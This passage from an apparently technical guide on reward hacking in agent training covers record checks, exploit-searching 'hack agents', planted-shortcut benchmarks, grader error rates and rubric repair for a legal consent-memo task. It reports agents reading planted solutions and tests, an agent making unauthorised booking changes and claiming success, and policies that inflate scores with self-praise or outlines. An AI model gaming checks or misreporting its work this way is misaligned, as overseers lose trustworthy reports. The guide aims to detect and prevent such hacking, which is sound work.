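The builder also has to decide what happens when scoring fails. If every error cancels the rollout, an agent that can cause errors can avoid low scores. Zarov and colleagues rejected one isolation design for this reason. But counting every error as zero penalizes honest work for software faults. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the scoring on a saved copy of the work, then investigate any task where scoring keeps failing.

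### Checking the final records

The fourth repair is to check what else the agent changed. For its office tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* includes tests for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases. Microsoft's ThinkingBox applies this kind of record check to a whole set of business tasks.

ThinkingBox simulates support work at five invented organisations, including a hotel company, a car insurer and a bank. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses software tools to look up and change records. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe how a program then compares the final database with the one that correct work would have produced. The program lists differences field by field. It detects wrong values and missing entries, as well as duplicates and changes to records that the task did not involve. The agent may take any sequence of steps as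 long as the final state is right. The verdict is a product:

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

Each $c_i$ is 1 if check $i$ passes and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the whole score zero.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) gives an example of what checking the records catches. A traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which under company policy requires a manager's approval first. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It changed the room, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller everything was done. A grader that saw only this conversation might well have given it full marks. In an earlier case, an agent told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking was still empty.

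Microsoft's researchers then used the verdict as the reward for reinforcement learning. They trained the same model on 187 tasks outside the 507-task test set, chosen because it sometimes solved them and sometimes failed. After 50 training steps, the model left the hotel booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts. That result covers only unauthorised changes, so it doesn't show whether the agent also asked the manager for approval.

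The model passed 107 of the 507 test tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38, but it still failed at least once on the other 400. Its average success rate on a single attempt rose less sharply, from 51.7% to 60.8%, which means much of the improvement was in consistency.

Record checks work best when a task has one correct final state. Li, Ko and colleagues exclude workflows with several defensible outcomes. On 477 of their 507 tasks, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's final message, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. On the other 30, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the message, such as whether it kept confidential information private.

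In the consent task, a program could confirm that the memo exists under the right client number, that all 40 contracts are unchanged and that no email went to a counterparty. If the agent also had to mark each contract "yes" or "no" in a register, the program could check those answers. It couldn't check whether the memo's interpretation of a clause is correct, whether it explains the risk or whether its advice is sound. It also couldn't detect the file-name shortcut, because the shortcut produces a correct register.

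A check for unintended changes should multiply the rubric score instead of adding a criterion. Suppose the agent that wrote Memo A, the best of the four memos in the earlier example, had also overwritten one of the seller's contracts. The builder could add a criterion that gives 3 points for leaving every contract unchanged, which raises the maximum score from 18 to 21. The second method in the table keeps the original rubric and multiplies the score by zero if any contract has changed.

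| Method | Memo A (altered a contract) | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D | Advantage of Memo A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra criterion, out of 21 | 14 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 0.58 |
| Rubric score multiplied by the record check, out of 18 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 9 | −1.67 |

With the extra criterion, Memo A still scores above the group average, so training reinforces the whole rollout, including the step that damaged the contract. Multiplying the score by the record check result makes Memo A's advantage negative.

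An all-or-nothing check is appropriate for damage to other people's records, but partial credit works better for legal findings such as the list of contracts. None of the four memos lists all six contracts, so an all-or-nothing check would give every memo zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

### Using an agent to find exploits

The fifth repair is to have an agent search for leaks that remain after the known ones are closed. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a "hack agent" whose only job is to earn the reward without doing the task. Its instructions include examples of exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from an installed copy of the same project. It tries these and then looks for others.

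The hack agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up did not cover. The developers fixed these and ran the agent again, but it kept finding more, so they repeated the process until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. A single pass was not enough, likely in part because an agent with an easy route to the reward has little need to look for a harder one. In OpenSWE, for example, downloads from GitHub became important once the project history no longer contained the fix.

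Even a final pass that finds nothing is only limited evidence that a task has no exploits. If 100 independent attempts all fail to find one, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a group of 16 training rollouts has a 39% chance of including at least one exploit. This assumes that the policy searches as well as the hack agent does, and the policy may get better at searching during training. *MiMo-V2.6* therefore kept auditing throughout training, and the share of rollouts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2%.

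In an outside check, Zarov and colleagues found the original implementation still available in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks. It isn't clear whether the hack agent had screened these tasks, but anyone who reuses a published environment should repeat the search.

Such faults are common in public tasks. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and had agents make more than 40,000 attempts at them, with instructions to look for exploits. They confirmed that 331 tasks, or about 18%, were hackable. The true number could be higher, since the attempts may have missed some.

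Office tasks need a different version of this search because an exploit may be a poor memo that satisfies the rubric. Reflection AI uses two kinds of attacker for these tasks. One sees the rubric and scoring instructions and tries to earn credit without achieving the task's purpose. The other sees only what the agent in training would see, so it can reveal missing information and shortcuts in the files. Two graders then assess the same finished documents. One applies the rubric, and the other independently judges whether the work meets the professional goal. A document that passes the rubric but fails the goal points to a flaw in the scoring.

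A builder could run both attackers on the consent task. The attacker without the rubric would be the better test for leaks, because anything it finds is also available to the policy. The attacker with the rubric should quickly find that listing all 40 contracts loses only 3 points.

### Planting a shortcut to measure hacking

A builder may also want to know how often a particular model takes a shortcut when one is available. Reading transcripts is slow, and a model that reviews them can make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting shortcuts that software can detect whenever an agent uses them.

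In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in an extra folder, with a note identifying the contents. A monitoring program recorded any access to the planted files. They tested five models with no warning and with four increasingly specific warnings, collecting 2,225 transcripts for about $2,500.

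With no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning about vulnerabilities reduced this to 15.9%, a hint about an information leak reduced it to 5.7%, and telling the model not to access solutions or tests reduced it to zero. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 47.7% without a warning to 59.8% with the general one, and it was still 16.3% when the instructions explicitly prohibited reading the folder.

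The general warning is the realistic case, because a builder who knew about a specific leak would remove it. Warnings were even less effective in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks with synthetic data. Across seven agents, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking, and prompts that emphasised valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. A builder should therefore treat an instruction not to cheat as a supplement to the repairs above.

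A record of file access doesn't show why the agent opened the file. In the runs without a warning, the models had no instruction to stay out of the folder. In one of these runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Disclosing the source is very different from concealing it, but in training the agent would get a reward either way for work it hadn't done.

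The monitor also misses any exploit that doesn't touch the planted files, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower limits. How a model behaves with one kind of shortcut may not predict how it behaves with another. They also ran four of the models on impossible coding tasks. Of those four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on the impossible tasks.

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark keeps the sort of metadata and scoring files that ordinary test environments leave within reach, rather than planting exploits, and logs whether agents use them. Among 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' training also differed in other ways,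 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Thaman also used the benchmark to test repairs, which were restricting file access, protecting the scoring files, verifying individual steps and varying intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. No single measure achieved more than about half of the reduction in the exploit rate.

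Models exploited shortcuts more often on harder tasks, even though the same shortcuts were available. Claude Opus 4.5's exploit rate rose from zero to 1.2%, and o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be conclusive by itself, but no model's rate fell. Builders should measure hacking on the hardest tasks they plan to use in training, where honest work is least likely to succeed.

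These benchmarks use coding and data tasks, but their method would be easy to apply to the consent task. The builder could add a folder labelled as reviewer material, log every access to it and put a false answer inside, such as a memo that names a seventh contract. An agent that listed the seventh contract would probably have copied the memo, especially if the log recorded it opening the folder. Rollouts with the planted folder should earn no reward for copied work, or the test would train the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

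## Measuring how often the grader is wrong

A record check can't establish whether the consent memo's reading of the contracts is correct, so the grader has to judge that. The grader will sometimes credit a criterion the memo does not meet, as it did with the remark about supply agreements. To measure how often this happens, the builder needs a second, more reliable set of marks on the same work.

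### Comparing two sets of marks

The builder samples outputs from the policy about to be trained. The candidate grader and a reference panel of stronger models from several companies then mark every criterion separately. A false credit is a criterion that the grader accepts and the panel rejects, and a false rejection is the reverse.

Suppose the builder collects 100 consent memos. The rubric has ten criteria (six contracts, two deal facts, the file format and the penalty for wrong contracts), which makes 1,000 marks. For the penalty, "met" means that the memo avoided the fault. The result might look like this:

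| | Panel: met | Panel: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader credits | 570 | 60 | 630 |
| Grader rejects | 30 | 340 | 370 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The grader agrees with the panel on 91% of the 1,000 marks, but it is wrong more often on unmet criteria than on met ones. It credits 60 of the 400 unmet criteria, a false-credit rate of 15%, and rejects 30 of the 600 met ones, a false-rejection rate of 5%. Some papers divide both counts by the total number of marks, which would give 6% and 3% here, so builders comparing published rates should check the denominator.

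Agreement is even less informative when most criteria are met. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers marked 2,464 criteria on 24 banking tasks and judged 66.3% of them met. A grader that accepted everything would agree with the bankers 66.3% of the time without finding any faults. The paper therefore calculates an F1 score for the unmet criteria, which combines the share of unmet criteria that the grader catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. A grader that accepts everything scores zero. In the example above, the two shares are 85% and 92%, for an F1 of 0.88.

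With 400 unmet criteria, the 15% false-credit rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The true margin is wider because ten marks on one memo are not independent, so sampling more memos is better than adding criteria.

The builder should repeat the comparison on outputs from later in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, recommends reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. In one study it covers, a grader without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing. That study involved no reinforcement learning, but a policy also gets stronger as it trains.

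### Why false credits do more damage

If a grader made its mistakes at random, training could tolerate many of them. Let $r^*$ be 1 for work that deserves credit and 0 for work that does not, and let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the false-credit and false-rejection rates. The average reward $\tilde r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the difference between good and bad work, multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. This factor is Youden's J, the statistic used earlier to correct for guessing. It is 0.80 for the example grader, so the policy would still learn to prefer good work, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions and the policy still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards.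 Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so this tolerance varies.

However, language models don't make mistakes at random. A phrase that misleads a grader once will often mislead it again, and a policy can learn to use it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with decimal sums, whose answers a program can check exactly, by adding specific errors to the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a common format, the policy stopped using that format and reached nearly the same accuracy, but later.

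The effect of false credits depended heavily on what the checker wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi reported that accuracy stopped improving at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing "python", as the policy learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. "Certainly" did less harm because the policy could add it to an otherwise normal calculation.

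The same difference would appear in the consent task. If the grader wrongly rejected memos that list contracts in a table, the policy could learn to write in paragraphs instead, but it would still have to read the contracts. If the grader credited vague remarks about supply agreements, the policy could put one in every memo and read less of the contracts.

A low false-credit rate before training is only limited evidence that the grader will be reliable during training, because the policy may rarely produce the phrase that misleads the grader at first. Egashira and colleagues observed complete collapse from a very low initial rate. In another comparison, one error pattern caused a collapse, while another with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

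Gupta and Joshi report that false rejections slow early learning and can lower final accuracy, and that rejecting a whole category of good answers can halt progress. But they conclude that graders using rubrics mostly err by accepting too much.

### Training with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues followed this procedure from the first sample to the end of training. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. Several candidate graders marked the answers, and the researchers compared those marks with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Error rates in the table are percentages of all criteria.

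| Grader | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False credits, medical | False credits, science | False rejections, medical | False rejections, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
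| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Every grader gave more false credits than false rejections. The false-credit rates are higher when calculated as shares of only the unmet criteria. Before training, the policy earned only about a quarter of the available medical reward from the panel. If that means roughly three quarters of the medical criteria were unmet, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one in seven of those, and Qwen3-30B-A3B about half.

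The researchers then trained the policy four times, once in each subject with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The medical runs used 12,519 questions and the science runs 19,806, and all other settings were the same. The strong grader costs much more to run, which is partly why builders still use weak ones. Every 25 training steps, the panel marked answers to 300 test questions in each subject, but its marks were never used as rewards.

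With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. To measure how much of the apparent progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate:

$$\text{Exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}\,U_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for question $i$. $N$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint. $U$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it.

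For example, if the grader newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 78 of them, the exploitation rate is 78/200, or 39%. That was the rate at the start of the medical run with the weak grader. By the end it was 65%, equivalent to the whole panel rejecting 130 of 200 new credits. In science, the rate with the weak grader rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

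The increase is more informative than the starting level. Even an unchanged policy gives slightly different answers each time, so the grader will newly credit some criteria by mistake at any checkpoint. A rate of 39% at the first checkpoint therefore does not prove that the policy had already learned to exploit the grader.

The rate can rise because the grader gives more false credits or because it gives fewer correct ones. If the grader newly credited only 120 criteria and the panel rejected the same 78, the rate would again be 65%, although the number of false credits had not changed. A builder should therefore report the counts as well as the rate. In these runs, the weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one.

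Larger policies had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models gave better answers according to the panel, but a similar share of their new credits was false.

HealthBench provided an outside check. Training with the weak grader raised the policy's score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The weak grader's reward alone would have given no reason to stop at step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues also derived a stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities.

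Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact percentages could change with another random seed. Mahmoud and colleagues found rubric gaps even in the strong-grader runs.

### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training grader had failed. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three types. The legal examples in the table are invented.

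| Type | Share | Criterion | What the memo says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | States that Halden Freight must consent and must receive 30 days' written notice | "Halden Freight must consent to the sale." | The notice period |
| Unstated content inferred | 34.6% | States that the landlord may end the lease if the sale closes without consent | "The landlord's consent should be obtained before closing." | The consequence |
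| Related topic accepted for the precise claim | 29.4% | States that the software licence cannot pass to a competitor of the licensor | "The software licence restricts transfers." | The actual restriction |

The most common error within these types, at 32.9% of all cases, was crediting a criterion with two required parts when the answer met only one. The graders already had instructions to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so repeating that more firmly is unlikely to be enough.

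The weak grader made more mistakes than the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. This makes the types useful for testing a new grader. For each criterion in the consent rubric, a builder could write one sentence for each type that almost meets the criterion in that way, where the criterion allows it, and check that the grader rejects them all. The test needs no trained policy and would take an afternoon.

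GPT-5.4 helped decide which credits were false and then explained why, which is a weakness of the classification. Anyone who relies on the exact shares should have people read a sample of the cases.

### Adding a known bias to the grader

Near-miss sentences test for mistakes that the builder can already describe. It is harder to learn how a policy discovers a grader's preferences during training, because nobody can observe the true quality of its work directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the score as a sum:

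$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the part of the score that comes from features the grader favours for the wrong reasons, such as length or flattery. Noise is random variation in the score. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias rises during training while the average true quality stays the same or falls.

In an ordinary run, only the total score is visible. The test environment CHERRL makes one bias visible by adding it deliberately. One grader marks the answer against the rubric. A second checks only for a chosen feature, such as a sentence praising the answer, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it. The policy trains on the sum, but the researchers record the two scores separately.

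This incentive is strong enough to favor Memo C, one of the two weakest of the four consent memos, over the honest Memo A. Memo C scored 9 of 18 points, or 0.50, but if it also called itself thorough and accurate, the bonus would raise its reward to 1.00, above Memo A's 0.78. Its advantage would rise from −0.94 to 1.45, while Memo A's would fall from 1.41 to 0.23. The average gap between the two rewards equals the bonus multiplied by the share of memos that contain self-praise, which here would be 0.125. A rising gap therefore shows directly that the policy is using the bias.

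Wang, Hao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on two datasets, each time with a bonus for one of four features, which were particular words, a tone of blessing, a set format and self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. Three of the six cases began after step 300, so a 200-step pilot run would have missed them.

The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early in training, and the policy took 460 and 478 steps to begin exploiting it. The self-praise bias then did the most harm. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

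These experiments show how a policy responds to a clear and generous bonus, but they don't measure how large the biases of ordinary graders are. The grader that supplies the "clean" score is also a language model and has its own biases.

### Claims of correctness instead of content

Self-praise also appears when nobody adds a bonus for it. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, early runs produced answers with statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader into giving high rewards.

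In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such claims can inflate a score. They first trained a model to imitate answers from a stronger model that had seen each rubric and been told to maximise the score. They then applied reinforcement learning with science rubrics, using Qwen3-32B as the grader. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the resulting model replied that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." It received full marks. A model trained by another method wrote out formulas and received 0.648.

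After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers searched 4,096 of the model's responses for claims of this kind and flagged 3,082 responses (75.2%). The same grader then marked the flagged responses again, with instructions not to credit claims of correctness and to quote supporting text. The mean score of all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Only the flagged responses were regraded, so their scores fell by an average of 0.54. A program then removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer, which lowered the overall mean to 0.40.

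The false scores also prevented further learning. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight responses got full marks under the original grading, so the rubric score was no higher for a real derivation than for a claim to have written one.

In a separate run, the stronger model had no instruction to maximise the score. The policy then learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it told the reader to discuss performance and provide an example, but did neither. The grader gave this response 30 out of 30. Regrading the run's responses lowered their mean score from 0.68 to 0.36.

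An agent writing a consent memo could exploit the grader in the same two ways. It could say that it had reviewed all 40 contracts and identified every consent requirement, or it could advise the buyer to check each agreement for change-of-control clauses. Both sentences might appear in a good memo, but neither identifies a contract.

### Requiring quoted evidence

*AdvancedIF* describes two defences. The developers added one criterion against features such as lengthy self-evaluation and another requiring a complete final sentence. They also trained the grader on human marks, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728. They report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. But their reward was all-or-nothing, so one sentence of self-praise could lose an answer its whole reward. In a weighted rubric like the one for the consent memo, failing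 the same criterion would lose only that criterion's points, and a policy might gain more from self-praise than it lost.

Requiring a quotation for each criterion addresses the fault. Before crediting a memo for naming Halden Freight, the grader must copy the sentence that names it, and a program confirms that the sentence is in the memo. Wang, Shi and colleagues used this method for their final comparisons. Their results don't show how much the quotations contributed, because the new instructions also told the grader to ignore claims of correctness.

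The regrading results also don't show how much honest work the stricter instructions would wrongly reject. The score of the policy trained by the other method fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the grader regraded only the 1.7% of its responses that the search had flagged. A builder who adopts quotations should therefore measure false rejections again on a full sample.

In *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) points out that a quotation identifies a passage but does not prove that the passage meets the criterion. The three sentences in the table of false credits are all real quotations from the invented memos, but none of them supports the credit given. A quotation also can't prove that something is absent, such as wrongly listed contracts, so for that criterion the grader or a program has to check the whole list.

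### Errors the panel can share

All these measurements depend on the panel, which is itself made of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such models are. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 natural language inference examples, each with 100 human labels for comparison. If $k$ graders make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

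$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The correlation between the models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. A panel of three with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.68. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they count a credit as false only when all three panel models reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if these unanimous rejections are nearly always right. If the three models make the same mistake, the true rate could be lower than reported.

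They checked the panel against roughly 3,200 expert marks in each subject, using the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected in the medical run with the strong grader may therefore have been correct. The weak grader scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. These results support the ranking of the two graders more firmly than they support the exact exploitation rates.

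### From short answers to professional files

The training experiments with natural grader errors used single written answers in medicine and science, capped at 2,000 tokens in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. An agent's work may include a spreadsheet, a presentation and changes to several records. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found no study of how errors in grading such work affect training.

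Dücker and colleagues studied the grading of agent work before any training on the grader's scores. Their 24 banking tasks had a median of 104 criteria. Two bankers marked every criterion and agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The largest group of criteria, about a fifth, required the grader to recalculate a figure from its inputs.

These checks are difficult for a grader that sees only text, because converting a spreadsheet to text can remove its formulas. The researchers built Gandalf, a grader that has read-only access to the original files and runs its own checks on them. Using the inexpensive model Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.864 on unmet criteria, about the same as the best existing grader (0.852) at a fifth of the cost. A grader that read only the agent's transcript scored close to the best graders on personal-productivity tasks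 but not on the banking files. A builder should therefore test the grader on the same file types the agent will produce.

Measuring grader error is harder in legal work because even experts may disagree on the right marks. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts. They had a model solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. A rubric written for the specific task brings an AI model's grades closer to human ones than any other measure does. But Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders accept a defensible answer that differs from the model solution.

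In the consent task, one of the six contracts might prohibit assignment without mentioning a change of control. A lawyer could argue that selling the company's shares does not assign the contract, since the same company remains a party to it. If the rubric lists that contract as needing consent, the grader and the whole panel may reject the argument, and comparing their marks will show no error. To catch this, at least two lawyers should mark a sample of memos independently and without seeing the panel's marks. The builder should report how often the lawyers disagree with each other and with the grader. Harvey, a legal AI company, has compared graders on legal agent work, and its results are best discussed with its training run.

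## Repairing rubrics that reward the wrong work

Even a grader that never made a mistake would give bad work a high score if the rubric allowed it, as the consent rubric does. In the file-name tests, a memo that listed all 40 contracts and nothing else earned 13 of 18 points. Copying in the two deal facts raises its score to 15 (0.83), above the 14 (0.78) for the honest Memo A.

A list of every contract in the folder gives the buyer no information, but training would favour it. If the list replaced Memo B in the earlier group of four, its advantage would be 1.17, compared with 0.81 for Memo A.

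### How heavy the penalty has to be

Suppose the negative criterion weighs $W$ instead of 3. Memo A earns 11 points for what it contains and $W$ for avoiding wrong contracts. The full list earns 15 whatever $W$ is. Memo A therefore wins only if

$$\frac{11+W}{15+W} > \frac{15}{15+W}, \quad\text{that is, if } W > 4.$$

A weight of 5 would put Memo A ahead, by 0.80 to 0.75, but the deduction would still be flat, so a memo that names all six contracts and one unnecessary one would also score 0.75 and lose to Memo A, which misses two consents. A buyer would probably prefer the memo with the extra name, because sending one unnecessary letter does less harm than missing a consent, which can lose the buyer the contract.

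A better repair scores the list as a whole. The last column of the table replaces the 15 points for the list (12 for right names and 3 for no wrong ones) with 15 times Youden's J, which corrects for guessing. All the memos except the blank one state both deal facts.

| Memo | Flat penalty of 3 | Flat penalty of 5 | 15 × J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, in the right format | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Memo A: four right, none wrong | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
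| Six right, one wrong | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| All 40 contracts | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The grader then only has to copy out the contracts that the memo names, and a program does the arithmetic.

More generally, when a rubric adds up points, an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains. A rubric can instead give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. The consent rubric could give the 2 points for Halden Freight only if the memo names the contract and cites the clause that requires consent, so a bare list of names would earn nothing. The grader should still judge the two parts separately and let a program combine the verdicts, because graders often credit a two-part criterion when the answer meets only one part.

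### What a policy learns from an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found a rubric gap of this kind in the medical run with the strong grader, where grader error was low. They compared answers from the trained model and the base model on 500 questions, using the three panel models as judges. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same judges preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

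| | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| Trained model | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |
| Change | +1.07 | −0.85 | −2.91 | −1.10 | −0.15 | −1.02 |

A stronger grader reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, quality fell by about 1 point with the strong grader and 2.3 with the weak one. In science, it fell by about 0.3 points with the strong grader and 1.7 with the weak one. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

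To look for a cause, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

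During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because one sentence about seeing a doctor fits almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

This evidence is correlational. When the policy met more presence criteria on a question, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but nobody retrained the model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the decline would disappear. The HealthBench results don't show whether it would, either. HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to faults, and overall quality on its questions fell by only 0.24 points. The smaller fall must come from the different questions, because the same trained model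 answered them and the judges rated its answers without a rubric.

The penalty for a fault has to exceed what padding can earn on the particular task, so no fixed share of a rubric's points is always enough. The consent rubric gives 3 of its 18 points (17%) to a fault criterion, about twice the share in the medical rubrics, and the full list still scores highest.

### Whether judges without a rubric are any better

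Perhaps the rubric was right and the judges who worked without it preferred short answers. Their instructions encouraged this by making conciseness one of the five qualities to rate and by requiring a lower score for a long list with several errors than for "a shorter response that is fully accurate".

Even the rating for factual correctness depended on length. It was based on the number of false claims, with the lowest mark for five or more, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would get a lower rating. In the data from Mahmoud and colleagues, the number of presence criteria an answer met had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false (−0.01). Some of the 78.4% preference for the base model therefore probably comes from the instructions.

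For professional work, though, counting false claims is reasonable. A buyer who acts on five false statements is worse off than one who acts on two, no matter how many true statements come with them.

Another judge, by contrast, favored longer answers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on fixed rubrics written by people. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judge compares two answers, rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. Corrected for length, the win rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%, so none of the gain remained.

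A judge without a rubric can thus lean either way, depending on its prompt. A builder who uses such a judge should run it with and without any instruction about brevity, and compare memos of similar length. Lawyers should also choose between pairs of memos without knowing which model wrote them. If they too prefer the untrained model's memos, the rubric is missing something they care about.

### Attacking the rubric before training

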